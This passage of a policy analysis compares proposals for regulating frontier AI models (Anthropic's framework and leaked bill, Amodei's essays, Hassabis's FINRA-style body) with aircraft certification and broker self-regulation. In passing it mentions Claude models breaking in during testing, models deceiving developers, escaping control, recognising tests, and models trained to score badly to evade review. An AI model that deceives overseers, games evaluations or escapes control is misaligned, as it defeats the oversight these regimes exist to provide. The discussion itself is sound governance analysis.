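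Anthropic's framework covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An aircraft type certificate, by contrast, covers the whole aircraft, including any unsafe feature that the rule writers did not foresee. Anthropic expects lawmakers to adjust the list of risks over time, but a new kind of danger would fall outside the framework until they did.

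Developers would have to test their models for all four risks and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, certify every year that they had followed it, and report on their overall risk at least every six months. They would have to issue a new system card whenever they deployed a model for general access that was materially more capable than their earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

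Developers would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", whereas the holder of a type certificate normally has 24 hours to report a serious defect. The definition covers only stolen or maliciously altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk. The break-ins by Claude models during testing would probably not have counted, because nobody was reported hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

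### Testing a model or reviewing the evidence

In his essay, Amodei asks for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", whereas the FAA mostly reviews tests that the applicant has run. Anthropic's framework is closer to the FAA's approach, because the developer runs its own evaluations and an independent evaluator examines them and gives a second opinion.

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the developer's most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. It would then state in a published review whether the report was rigorous, whether the developer had hidden anything important from the public, and whether the evaluator disagreed about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked.

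An organisation like METR would gain a lot from the framework, since developers now decide what it sees. The framework's evaluator would also be more independent than an American aviation delegate, since it could not have a financial interest in the developer. But a delegate can refuse to make a finding that the certificate requires, while the evaluator could only publish its disagreement and hope that an agency acted on it.

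In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, made a fuller case for outside review. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks meant to work even against a developer that is trying to deceive the auditor. Lawmakers could use these levels to specify how thorough an audit has to be. Otherwise, two companies could both claim an "independent audit" after very different amounts of scrutiny.

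The 737 MAX case supports the argument for giving outside testers deep access more than the complaint that companies assess their own products, because the FAA engineers responsible for reviewing MCAS were independent of Boeing but badly informed.

A developer might also pick the least demanding evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment was one of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic's framework requires developers to hire an evaluator, but random assignment is only something agencies "could" do.

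### When an agency could step in

Anthropic's framework requires documents and evaluations but doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release, so a model would go on sale even if the agency did nothing. A new airliner, by contrast, cannot carry passengers until the FAA approves its application.

Anthropic instead gives lawmakers a set of options for blocking or deterring dangerous models. In the main one, an agency would look for four violations: the developer did not complete or publish the required reports and evaluations; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator did not have enough time or access; or the developer's or evaluator's assessment found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

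Only the last of these is about danger, and it gives developers an incentive to underestimate risk. A developer commits a violation by honestly reporting a significant risk, but not by underestimating it, unless the evaluator catches the mistake. The evaluator may also catch problems late, because its main job is to review the most recent risk report, which could be nearly six months old. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by early November.

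The agency could then seek fines, or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also seek limits on a model already in use. A ban on further models is a strong threat to a company that depends on its next release, but it leaves the current model running.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, with a faster route for emergencies. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second restriction would have been a serious handicap in the case of the MAX, because Boeing had assessed an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic. A regulator that doubted this would have had to wait for Boeing or an outside evaluator to agree with it.

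Still, after the order against Fable 5, a developer has good reason to want some limits on a testing agency's power. An agency with the FAA's powers but without its rules could issue a similar order against any company that displeased the president.

### What the states already require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has debated the issue. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

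Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, goes further. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, identifies it as the first state law to require such audits.

None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before it releases a model. An annual audit could hardly provide that approval, because a developer may release several models between audits. An audit can check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, which makes it more like EASA's supervision of a manufacturer's design organisation than like a type certificate.

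### Two federal bills

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require third-party evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it includes standards and licensing for those evaluators. In return for a national system, it would override state laws on frontier AI, including the three above.

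Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and was circulating it privately in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and many people who had welcomed Amodei's essay were appalled.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). But they could certify their own qualifications, and the department could never set standards for them. In June, Anthropic had proposed publishing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

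The draft also made it hard to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, making its own case separately from anything an evaluator had found.

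The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft almost reverses the burden of proof in type certification. An aircraft applicant has to convince the FAA that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, whereas the draft would require the government to convince a judge that one was imminent. The evidence behind the withdrawal of Fable 5 would almost certainly have failed this test. Anthropic might regard that as an advantage, since it believed the withdrawal was a mistake. But evidence of a real danger might also fail, because tests done before release can show what a model can do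 much more easily than they can show that somebody is about to do it.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a translation of the June framework that left out some of what the company wants in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response at length. Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law and conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also promised to narrow the parts that would override state laws.

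Cimino argued that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to it, as they do for urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that an official can get a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. He wants frontier models taken down before the arguments are heard, because some AI disasters could be irreversible.

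Aviation practice supports Mowshowitz's position on this point, since the FAA can ground a fleet without first winning a lawsuit. A fair version of this power for AI would probably let the agency act at once but require it to defend the decision in court within days. The June framework included a similar provisional remedy, which would lapse if a court did not uphold it.

### What Amodei changed in November

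Amodei published further principles for legislation on 30 November, six weeks after the leak. Amodei (2026) calls them an early outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are considerably stricter than the leaked bill and in some ways stricter than the June framework.

Anthropic's CEO again asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license. Licensing was one option in June and was absent from the October draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. In an administrative process, an agency normally makes the decision, as the FAA does, though companies could presumably still challenge it in court.

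The largest change is that the government could also stop a developer from training a frontier model or using it internally. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This brings the proposal closer to aviation, where prototypes fly under experimental certificates, and it would cover the testing stage, when the summer's break-ins happened.

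Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside every frontier developer, with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator on site can notice that a model has changed since its last assessment without waiting for a document from the company, and one at Boeing might have heard about the new version of MCAS. The risk is that evaluators adopt the company's point of view, as FAA managers seem to have adopted Boeing's.

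His last two principles have no counterpart in type certification. One is a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, perhaps a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. The other would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry. The FAA doesn't consider whether aircraft in general are improving too quickly, and it has to certify any design that meets the rules.

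Amodei also moved away from the leaked bill's approach to state laws. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued over harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, which is notable given what he had written in October.

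Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, so a law would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.

### Queues and China

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that an FAA for AI would leave companies waiting in queues while China caught up.

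Aviation has many examples of long waits for approval, such as the 737-7's, which took eight years. Between June and November 2026, new versions of Mythos came out about 11 weeks apart on average. If each had needed a 30-day government review, the wait would have taken up well over a third of the time between versions, unless officials had worked alongside Anthropic's own testers.

Amodei makes much the same complaint about other regulators. In his June essay he warns that AI will produce so many new drugs that it will "jam or overload" an approval system that already takes seven or eight years. He does not explain why an AI authority would cope better with a large number of AI models. The authority might review small updates lightly, as the FAA does when a manufacturer amends a certificate. However, the MAX was also an update, and reviewers had thought its most dangerous feature was minor.

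The June framework mostly avoids queues because nobody has to approve a model before release. That is an advantage over type certification, but the framework gains it by omitting prior approval, the part of the FAA's system that Amodei invoked. Under the November principles, queues would return if licensed testers have to finish their work before a launch. A shortage of qualified testers would then delay models just as a shortage of FAA engineers delays aircraft.

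Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers down as well. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on using one model's answers to train a copy of it. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

This reply is good only if testing takes much less time than it does for an airliner, perhaps weeks, because export controls are unlikely to hold a competitor back for eight years. Much of the disagreement with Sacks therefore depends on how long a review would take, which none of these proposals settles.

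### Who gains from the rules

Sacks also sees regulatory capture, with the largest developers using the regulator against smaller rivals. Axios predicted this reaction on the day Amodei's first essay appeared. The suspicion is understandable because, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

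To avoid crushing start-ups, Amodei would exempt smaller firms by applying the rules only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Lawfare reports, however, that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. Large customers might, for instance, ask every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from the biggest. A fast-growing start-up also has to prepare for the rules before they apply to it.

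The leaked bill suggests a different kind of capture, because Anthropic, whatever its motive, drafted lenient terms for its own supervision. It asked for evaluators who certify themselves and a government that has to go to court. If it had wanted rules that only a rich company could survive, it would presumably have asked for expensive licensing and a strict authority. Hashim read the bill as an attempt by Anthropic to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that had already singled it out.

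Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public no matter how well the others behaved.

### How safe is safe enough

Critics of the leaked bill also objected that it did not define a safe model or let the Commerce Department define one later. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

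The June framework is better on this point, because it would let an agency write rules and update its guidance as the technology changed. But its standard is vague. The agency could act if an assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and nobody has given a number for "significant". The size of the harm is defined in California law, which Anthropic recommends following, for example as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

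Aviation sets a one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures, and the applicant and the FAA agree in advance on what will count as proof. Without something comparable for AI, two competent evaluators could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether the company may sell it.

The supply of evaluators is also a problem. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but under its framework developers would have only six months from the law's enactment to engage a qualified evaluator. The same few organisations would probably have to serve every large developer at once, while the government was still deciding what "qualified" meant.

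## Industry money for AI oversight

Anthropic's June framework lists several ways to pay independent evaluators without choosing one. About five weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed that the AI industry should pay for a single testing body. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, gets most of its money from their fees and is overseen by a federal agency.

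Google had already suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" of this kind in June, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who studies AI governance, had made a similar proposal in April. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) later supplied many of the details that Hassabis left open.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an oversight body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants independent members to hold a majority and would like some of them to be winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would need a lot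 of it to hire people whom AI companies also want and to pay for the computing power to run large tests.

The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Anthropic's framework instead relies on the amount of computation used in training, which is a rougher guide to what a model can do. But somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score badly. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That is plausible while review is voluntary, but less so once a failed test can keep a model off the market.

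At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once these tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The rule could also cover foreign models and models with published weights.

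In its compulsory form, this plan resembles type certification more closely than Anthropic's framework does, because nobody could release a frontier model without approval. The body would do more of the testing than the FAA does. It would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggests it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, a power no aviation authority has.

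Hassabis doesn't set a date for the change from voluntary to mandatory testing, or say what would prove that the tests work. Without a deadline, developers could keep the system voluntary for years by disputing whether the tests were good enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

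The plan still drew praise from people who rarely agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Some opponents of regulation also saw merit in it, including David Sacks, who dislikes the idea of an FAA for AI but preferred this plan to direct government regulation.

### How brokers pay for their regulator

FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry while a government agency supervises it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

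Most of FINRA's income comes from three fees, according to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*. One depends on a firm's revenue, one on how much it trades, and one on the number and roles of its registered staff. In its budget for 2026, FINRA (2026) expected operating revenues of $1,623 million. The firms it regulates had revenues of $776.8 billion in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*. Their regulator therefore costs them roughly:

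$1.623 billion / $776.8 billion ≈ 0.2 per cent of revenue

A broker can't avoid FINRA's fees by finding a cheaper regulator, because Congress has generally required brokers to join a body like FINRA since 1983. FINRA proposes its own fees and files them with the SEC.

FINRA, a non-profit organisation, returns some of its surplus to its member firms. FINRA (2026) reports a net income of $252.8 million for 2025, most of it from investments, after $150 million in rebates. EASA has instead spent part of its surplus from fees on outsourced certification work. Rebates are fair to firms that have paid too much, but they also give firms a direct financial interest in the regulator spending less.

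The SEC can add to or delete any of FINRA's rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its procedure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). If a private body overseeing AI needed the government's agreement before it could take a dangerous model offline, it might act too late, so a law would have to provide for very quick review.

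Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, have long accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. Kahn also cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". In the first year, FINRA didn't label a single firm, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in disputes with brokers, so it has an interest in finding FINRA lax, but that interest doesn't explain why FINRA labeled no firms at all.

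### What the White House did with the idea

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to the story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but the president hadn't seen it yet. The story left open who would fund the regulator, what it would test and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies.

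Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Vice President JD Vance found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their requests to a Trojan horse (Associated Press in the Salina Post, 2026, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*).

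The Treasury's plan had apparently changed by then. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, described a version in which the new body would report to a Treasury official (Gadinis (2026), *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). By early December the White House had not announced the body. Hassabis had hoped one would be operating before the end of the year, which now looks very unlikely.

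An executive order could have created only part of what Hassabis wants. Thomas thinks a president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and make federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow its standards. But only Congress could make every developer join and give the rules the force of law.

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the argument for a private body. The president can now dismiss the heads of almost all federal agencies at will, with the Federal Reserve as the exception. A president who wanted to favour one developer or punish another could therefore dismiss the head of an FAA for AI, but not the board of a private organisation. The private board would still be only partly protected, because it would need a government supervisor to approve its rules and budget, and the president would control the supervisor. Thomas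 would require the supervisor to give reasons for changing a rule and would let courts review disputes.

### Four ways to pay a tester

A levy like FINRA's is one of four main ways to pay for testing. Each gives the developer a different amount of control over the people who judge its model.

| How the tester is paid | Who sets the price | Who chooses the tester | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
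| Taxes | The legislature, through the budget | The government | The government; at present also the developer, by refusing access |
| Compulsory levy | The law, or the testing body with its supervisor's approval | The law, which names one body for every developer | The legislature |
| Pooled fund | The managers of the fund | The managers of the fund, perhaps by lot | The managers; if fees are voluntary, also the developer |
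| Developer hires its own tester | The developer and the tester, by negotiation | The developer | The developer or the tester |

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither depends on a developer for money. Both started with small budgets by industry standards. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, and in 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so $10 million would have paid ten for a year and left nothing for computers. Government pay is much lower, so the same budget covers more people, but it is harder to keep those whom AI companies want to hire.

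Tax funding also exposes a tester to politics. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people who have worked for AI companies reduces conflicts of interest, but it also rules out many of those who know how to test frontier models, because they learned how at the companies that build them.

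Under a compulsory levy, every developer pays and none can choose a different tester. EASA's fees work this way. American brokers also pay a levy for an organisation that doesn't regulate them. Under an SEC order, FINRA collects money from them for the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for state and local governments. Each firm pays according to its share of trading in municipal bonds, and FINRA's *GASB Accounting Support Fee* (2026) gives the total for 2026 as $15,754,700. The board gets the money it needs without asking brokers for it, and brokers have little reason to want its standards weakened, because the standards apply to governments rather than brokers.

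A pooled fund also collects money from the industry, but can spend it on several competing evaluators. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a pooled industry fund or with government money, so that they don't depend on any one developer. This would fit well with its idea of assigning evaluators at random. The company also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator's staff can take industry jobs, and would ideally like a government agency to be able to do the whole evaluation itself.

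The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out the most developed version of a pooled fund, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help new ones enter the market and decide which auditor examines which developer. Industry fees would pay for it, but participation would be voluntary. A company that expected a bad audit could stay out, leaving the others to cover more of the cost. The plan would therefore work much better if a law required the audits, or if large customers refused to buy from unaudited companies.

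Having a developer hire its own evaluator is the weakest arrangement, but also the easiest to start, because it needs no new institution. A law that requires only an "independent audit" may well result in this arrangement.

Developers can influence testers through access as well as payment. METR did its recent evaluations of Anthropic's models unpaid, but it could test them only because Anthropic let it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Even a well-funded tester would depend on the developer's permission if it had no legal right to see the models.

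### The warning from credit ratings

A company that wants to borrow by selling bonds usually pays a credit-rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. The company chooses the agency, so an agency with strict standards risks losing business to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky home loans, and investors who trusted those ratings lost heavily when borrowers stopped paying.

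Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the chief AI adviser at the US standards institute, consider this the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators. They raise it as a concern about FINRA-style proposals in general, but it applies best to developers that hire their own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories hired their own pollution auditors. It applies less well to FINRA, because a broker that dislikes FINRA's decision can't take its business elsewhere.

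With a levy, the risk is instead that the companies gain influence over the testing body as a whole. The Washington Examiner points out that FINRA regulates more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. Five companies can also agree on what they want from a regulator much more easily than 3,200 can.

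One common answer is to give public members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But critics call FINRA lenient despite this majority, and if they are right, a majority isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues also mention worries about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

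Thomas would try to get better public members by requiring each candidate to win the support of most of the industry governors and, separately, most of the independent ones. Developers would elect the industry governors, so no company would have a seat by right. These rules should produce public members whom the companies respect, but they would also let the developers, acting together, veto anyone they expected to be tough, which seems a large concession to make for that respect.

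Another answer is Thomas's proposal that Congress set a minimum levy, to keep the industry from underfunding the body, and a maximum, to limit the body's growth. He would also collect the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would spread the cost well beyond a few developers and reach foreign models that run on American computers. But some companies, including Google, both sell computing power and develop frontier models, so they would still be large contributors.

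The strictest option is to keep industry money out of writing the standards. Nguyen and colleagues want separate organisations to write the safety specifications, maintain the testing equipment and evaluate the models. AI companies could help pay for the shared equipment, but not for defining what "safe" means. This is a sensible division because a biased standard would affect every evaluation based on it, while a second evaluator can catch a single biased test.

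Setting standards should also be the cheapest part of oversight to fund without industry money. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board's levy is only about 1 per cent of FINRA's budget. AI standards would cost more than accounting standards, because somebody would have to run experiments to find out which tests predict real harm. But a government or a group of foundations could probably afford them, even if it couldn't pay to test every model.

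Accounting also shows that a standards body can become more independent after it is founded. Gadinis recounts that the profession's own organisations set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless that changed. In 2001 the members of a new board gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The reform worked because the committee wanted the SEC's recognition. Congress would have similar leverage over an AI body if it made official recognition depend on independence from the start.

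Even with these measures, a self-regulatory body would not be a full substitute for the government. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of financial crises that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Washington Examiner article, which makes a conservative case for a FINRA for AI, reaches a similar conclusion. Under its proposal, the private body would test models and recommend action, the government would make the binding decisions, and the whole arrangement would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

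### What a levy would cost

Suppose a testing body had to review every new model from five developers that each released five a year. If each review took 30 days, about two would be under way at any time. With 200 engineers who split their time evenly between reviews and developing new tests, the body could assign about 50 to each model.

At Thomas's figure of $1 million each, the engineers would cost $200 million a year. Suppose computing power, security and all other costs came to the same amount again. This second figure is much less certain, because it depends on how much computation the tests need. The total would be:

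200 × $1 million + $200 million = $400 million a year

If the developers together earned $100 billion a year from AI, the levy would be:

$400 million / $100 billion = 0.4 per cent of revenue

A rate of 0.4 per cent is about twice the share of revenue that brokers pay for FINRA. If the developers' combined revenue were $200 billion, the rate would fall to 0.2 per cent, almost the same as the brokers'. If it were only $50 billion, the rate would rise to 0.8 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Anthropic's framework, would pay $2 million a year, and one with $30 billion would pay $120 million.

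The larger developer would then provide 30 per cent of the body's budget. If that developer's revenue collapsed, the body could lose engineers just when a struggling company had the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. The body would need a financial reserve to guard against this, as FINRA has.

The speed of the reviews would probably matter more to developers than the levy. A charge of 0.4 per cent of annual revenue equals about a day and a half of sales. If a new model would raise sales by more than about 5 per cent, a 30-day delay would cost its developer more than a year's levy. A developer with a finished model, like an aircraft manufacturer waiting for a certificate, should therefore prefer a well-staffed testing body to a cheap one.

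## What carries over from aircraft to AI models

Type certification is a form of *approval regulation*, in which a company has to test a new product and a public authority uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asked what this kind of regulation needs and whether those needs can be met for AI. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who had also worked on the study of the US drug regulator's deadlines, takes most of his examples from medicines.

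According to Carpenter, the authority must be able to identify the product and its maker, notice when a company develops or tests such a product, and see the results. It must also know what can go wrong well enough to count the cases and estimate their probability. An airliner meets these conditions easily, because nobody could build one in secret and investigators have spent a century working out why aircraft crash.

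In January 2024 Carpenter thought that AI met the conditions poorly. He thought the greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release, and the lack of countable events that would indicate the risk of a catastrophe. Enforcement now looks easier, at least for the largest models, because a few well-known companies build them and publish system cards. Carpenter expected approval to be more feasible with few producers. The lack of countable events is still an obstacle.

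Other features of certification depend on further conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

| Feature of certification | Why it works for aircraft | Frontier models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer produces evidence and officials review it | The authority can refuse the certificate until it gets the data | Developers produce evidence, but outside the EU reviewers see only what developers allow |
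| Standards agreed before testing | Long service has shown what level of safety people accept | Missing for the most serious dangers |
| Approval of a fixed design | The design determines what the aircraft can do | Developers can freeze a model, but new tools and more computing power still change what it can do |
| Limits on use | Trained crews fly within known limits | Anyone can try almost anything |
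| Tests that predict service | An aircraft responds to a test as it would in service | Models often recognise tests |
| Time for review | Manufacturers sell a design for decades | New versions appear every few months |
| Grounding | Officials can find every aircraft | Possible for hosted models, but not for downloaded ones |
| Learning from accidents | One crash does limited harm | Possible for small failures, but not safe for catastrophic ones |

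### Who gathers the evidence and who judges it

Industries differ in how they divide the work of testing and review. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine of these arrangements, including aircraft certification, medical software approval and financial auditing. It splits the work into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Public bodies tended to do more of the work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or a company's claims were costly to verify. They also did more in industries with a few dominant companies. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps in aviation. But for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

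Frontier AI resembles aviation on these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and test its models from the outside. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

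The study describes who does the work in each industry, but it did not measure whether the arrangement makes anyone safer. Some of its measures are also rough, such as using the number of Google News results to estimate how much the public cares about a risk. It also overstates the government's role in aviation, since manufacturers collect most of the evidence and their own employees judge much of it. The 737 MAX showed that formal control does little good when officials don't know what they are approving.

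Still, the division of labour should carry over. A developer has the computers, the staff and the knowledge of its own model, just as Boeing has the wind tunnels. For this to work, a reviewer also needs the right to demand evidence. That right is missing, but a legislature could create it.

Officials reviewing AI models would probably have to do more of their own testing than the FAA does. If a wing survives the required load, a reviewer can learn most of what matters from a good report. But when a model fails to break into a network, the reviewer also has to know how hard the testers tried, because better instructions or tools might have let it succeed. An official who has never tried to draw out a model's abilities would find that hard to judge.

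### Standards before tests

Claude Mythos 5.2's biology tests show the problem with not agreeing on a pass mark in advance. In one exercise, teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepted that these results fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have met it.

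Aviation's numerical standards rest on wide agreement about what counts as safe, and there is much less agreement about AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. Nguyen and colleagues also note that benchmarks "saturate", meaning that the best models all score near the maximum, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

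The FAA deals with novel features by writing special conditions, and an AI authority could try the same. But the FAA used aluminium airliners as the standard of comparison in its conditions for the 787's composite body, so an AI authority would also need something to compare a new model with.

Tests for hacking and biological weapons could use what people can already do without the model as a baseline. Testers can give the same task to a group with the model and a group without it, and measure the difference. Loss of control has no comparable baseline, because no earlier product could act against its maker's wishes in this way.

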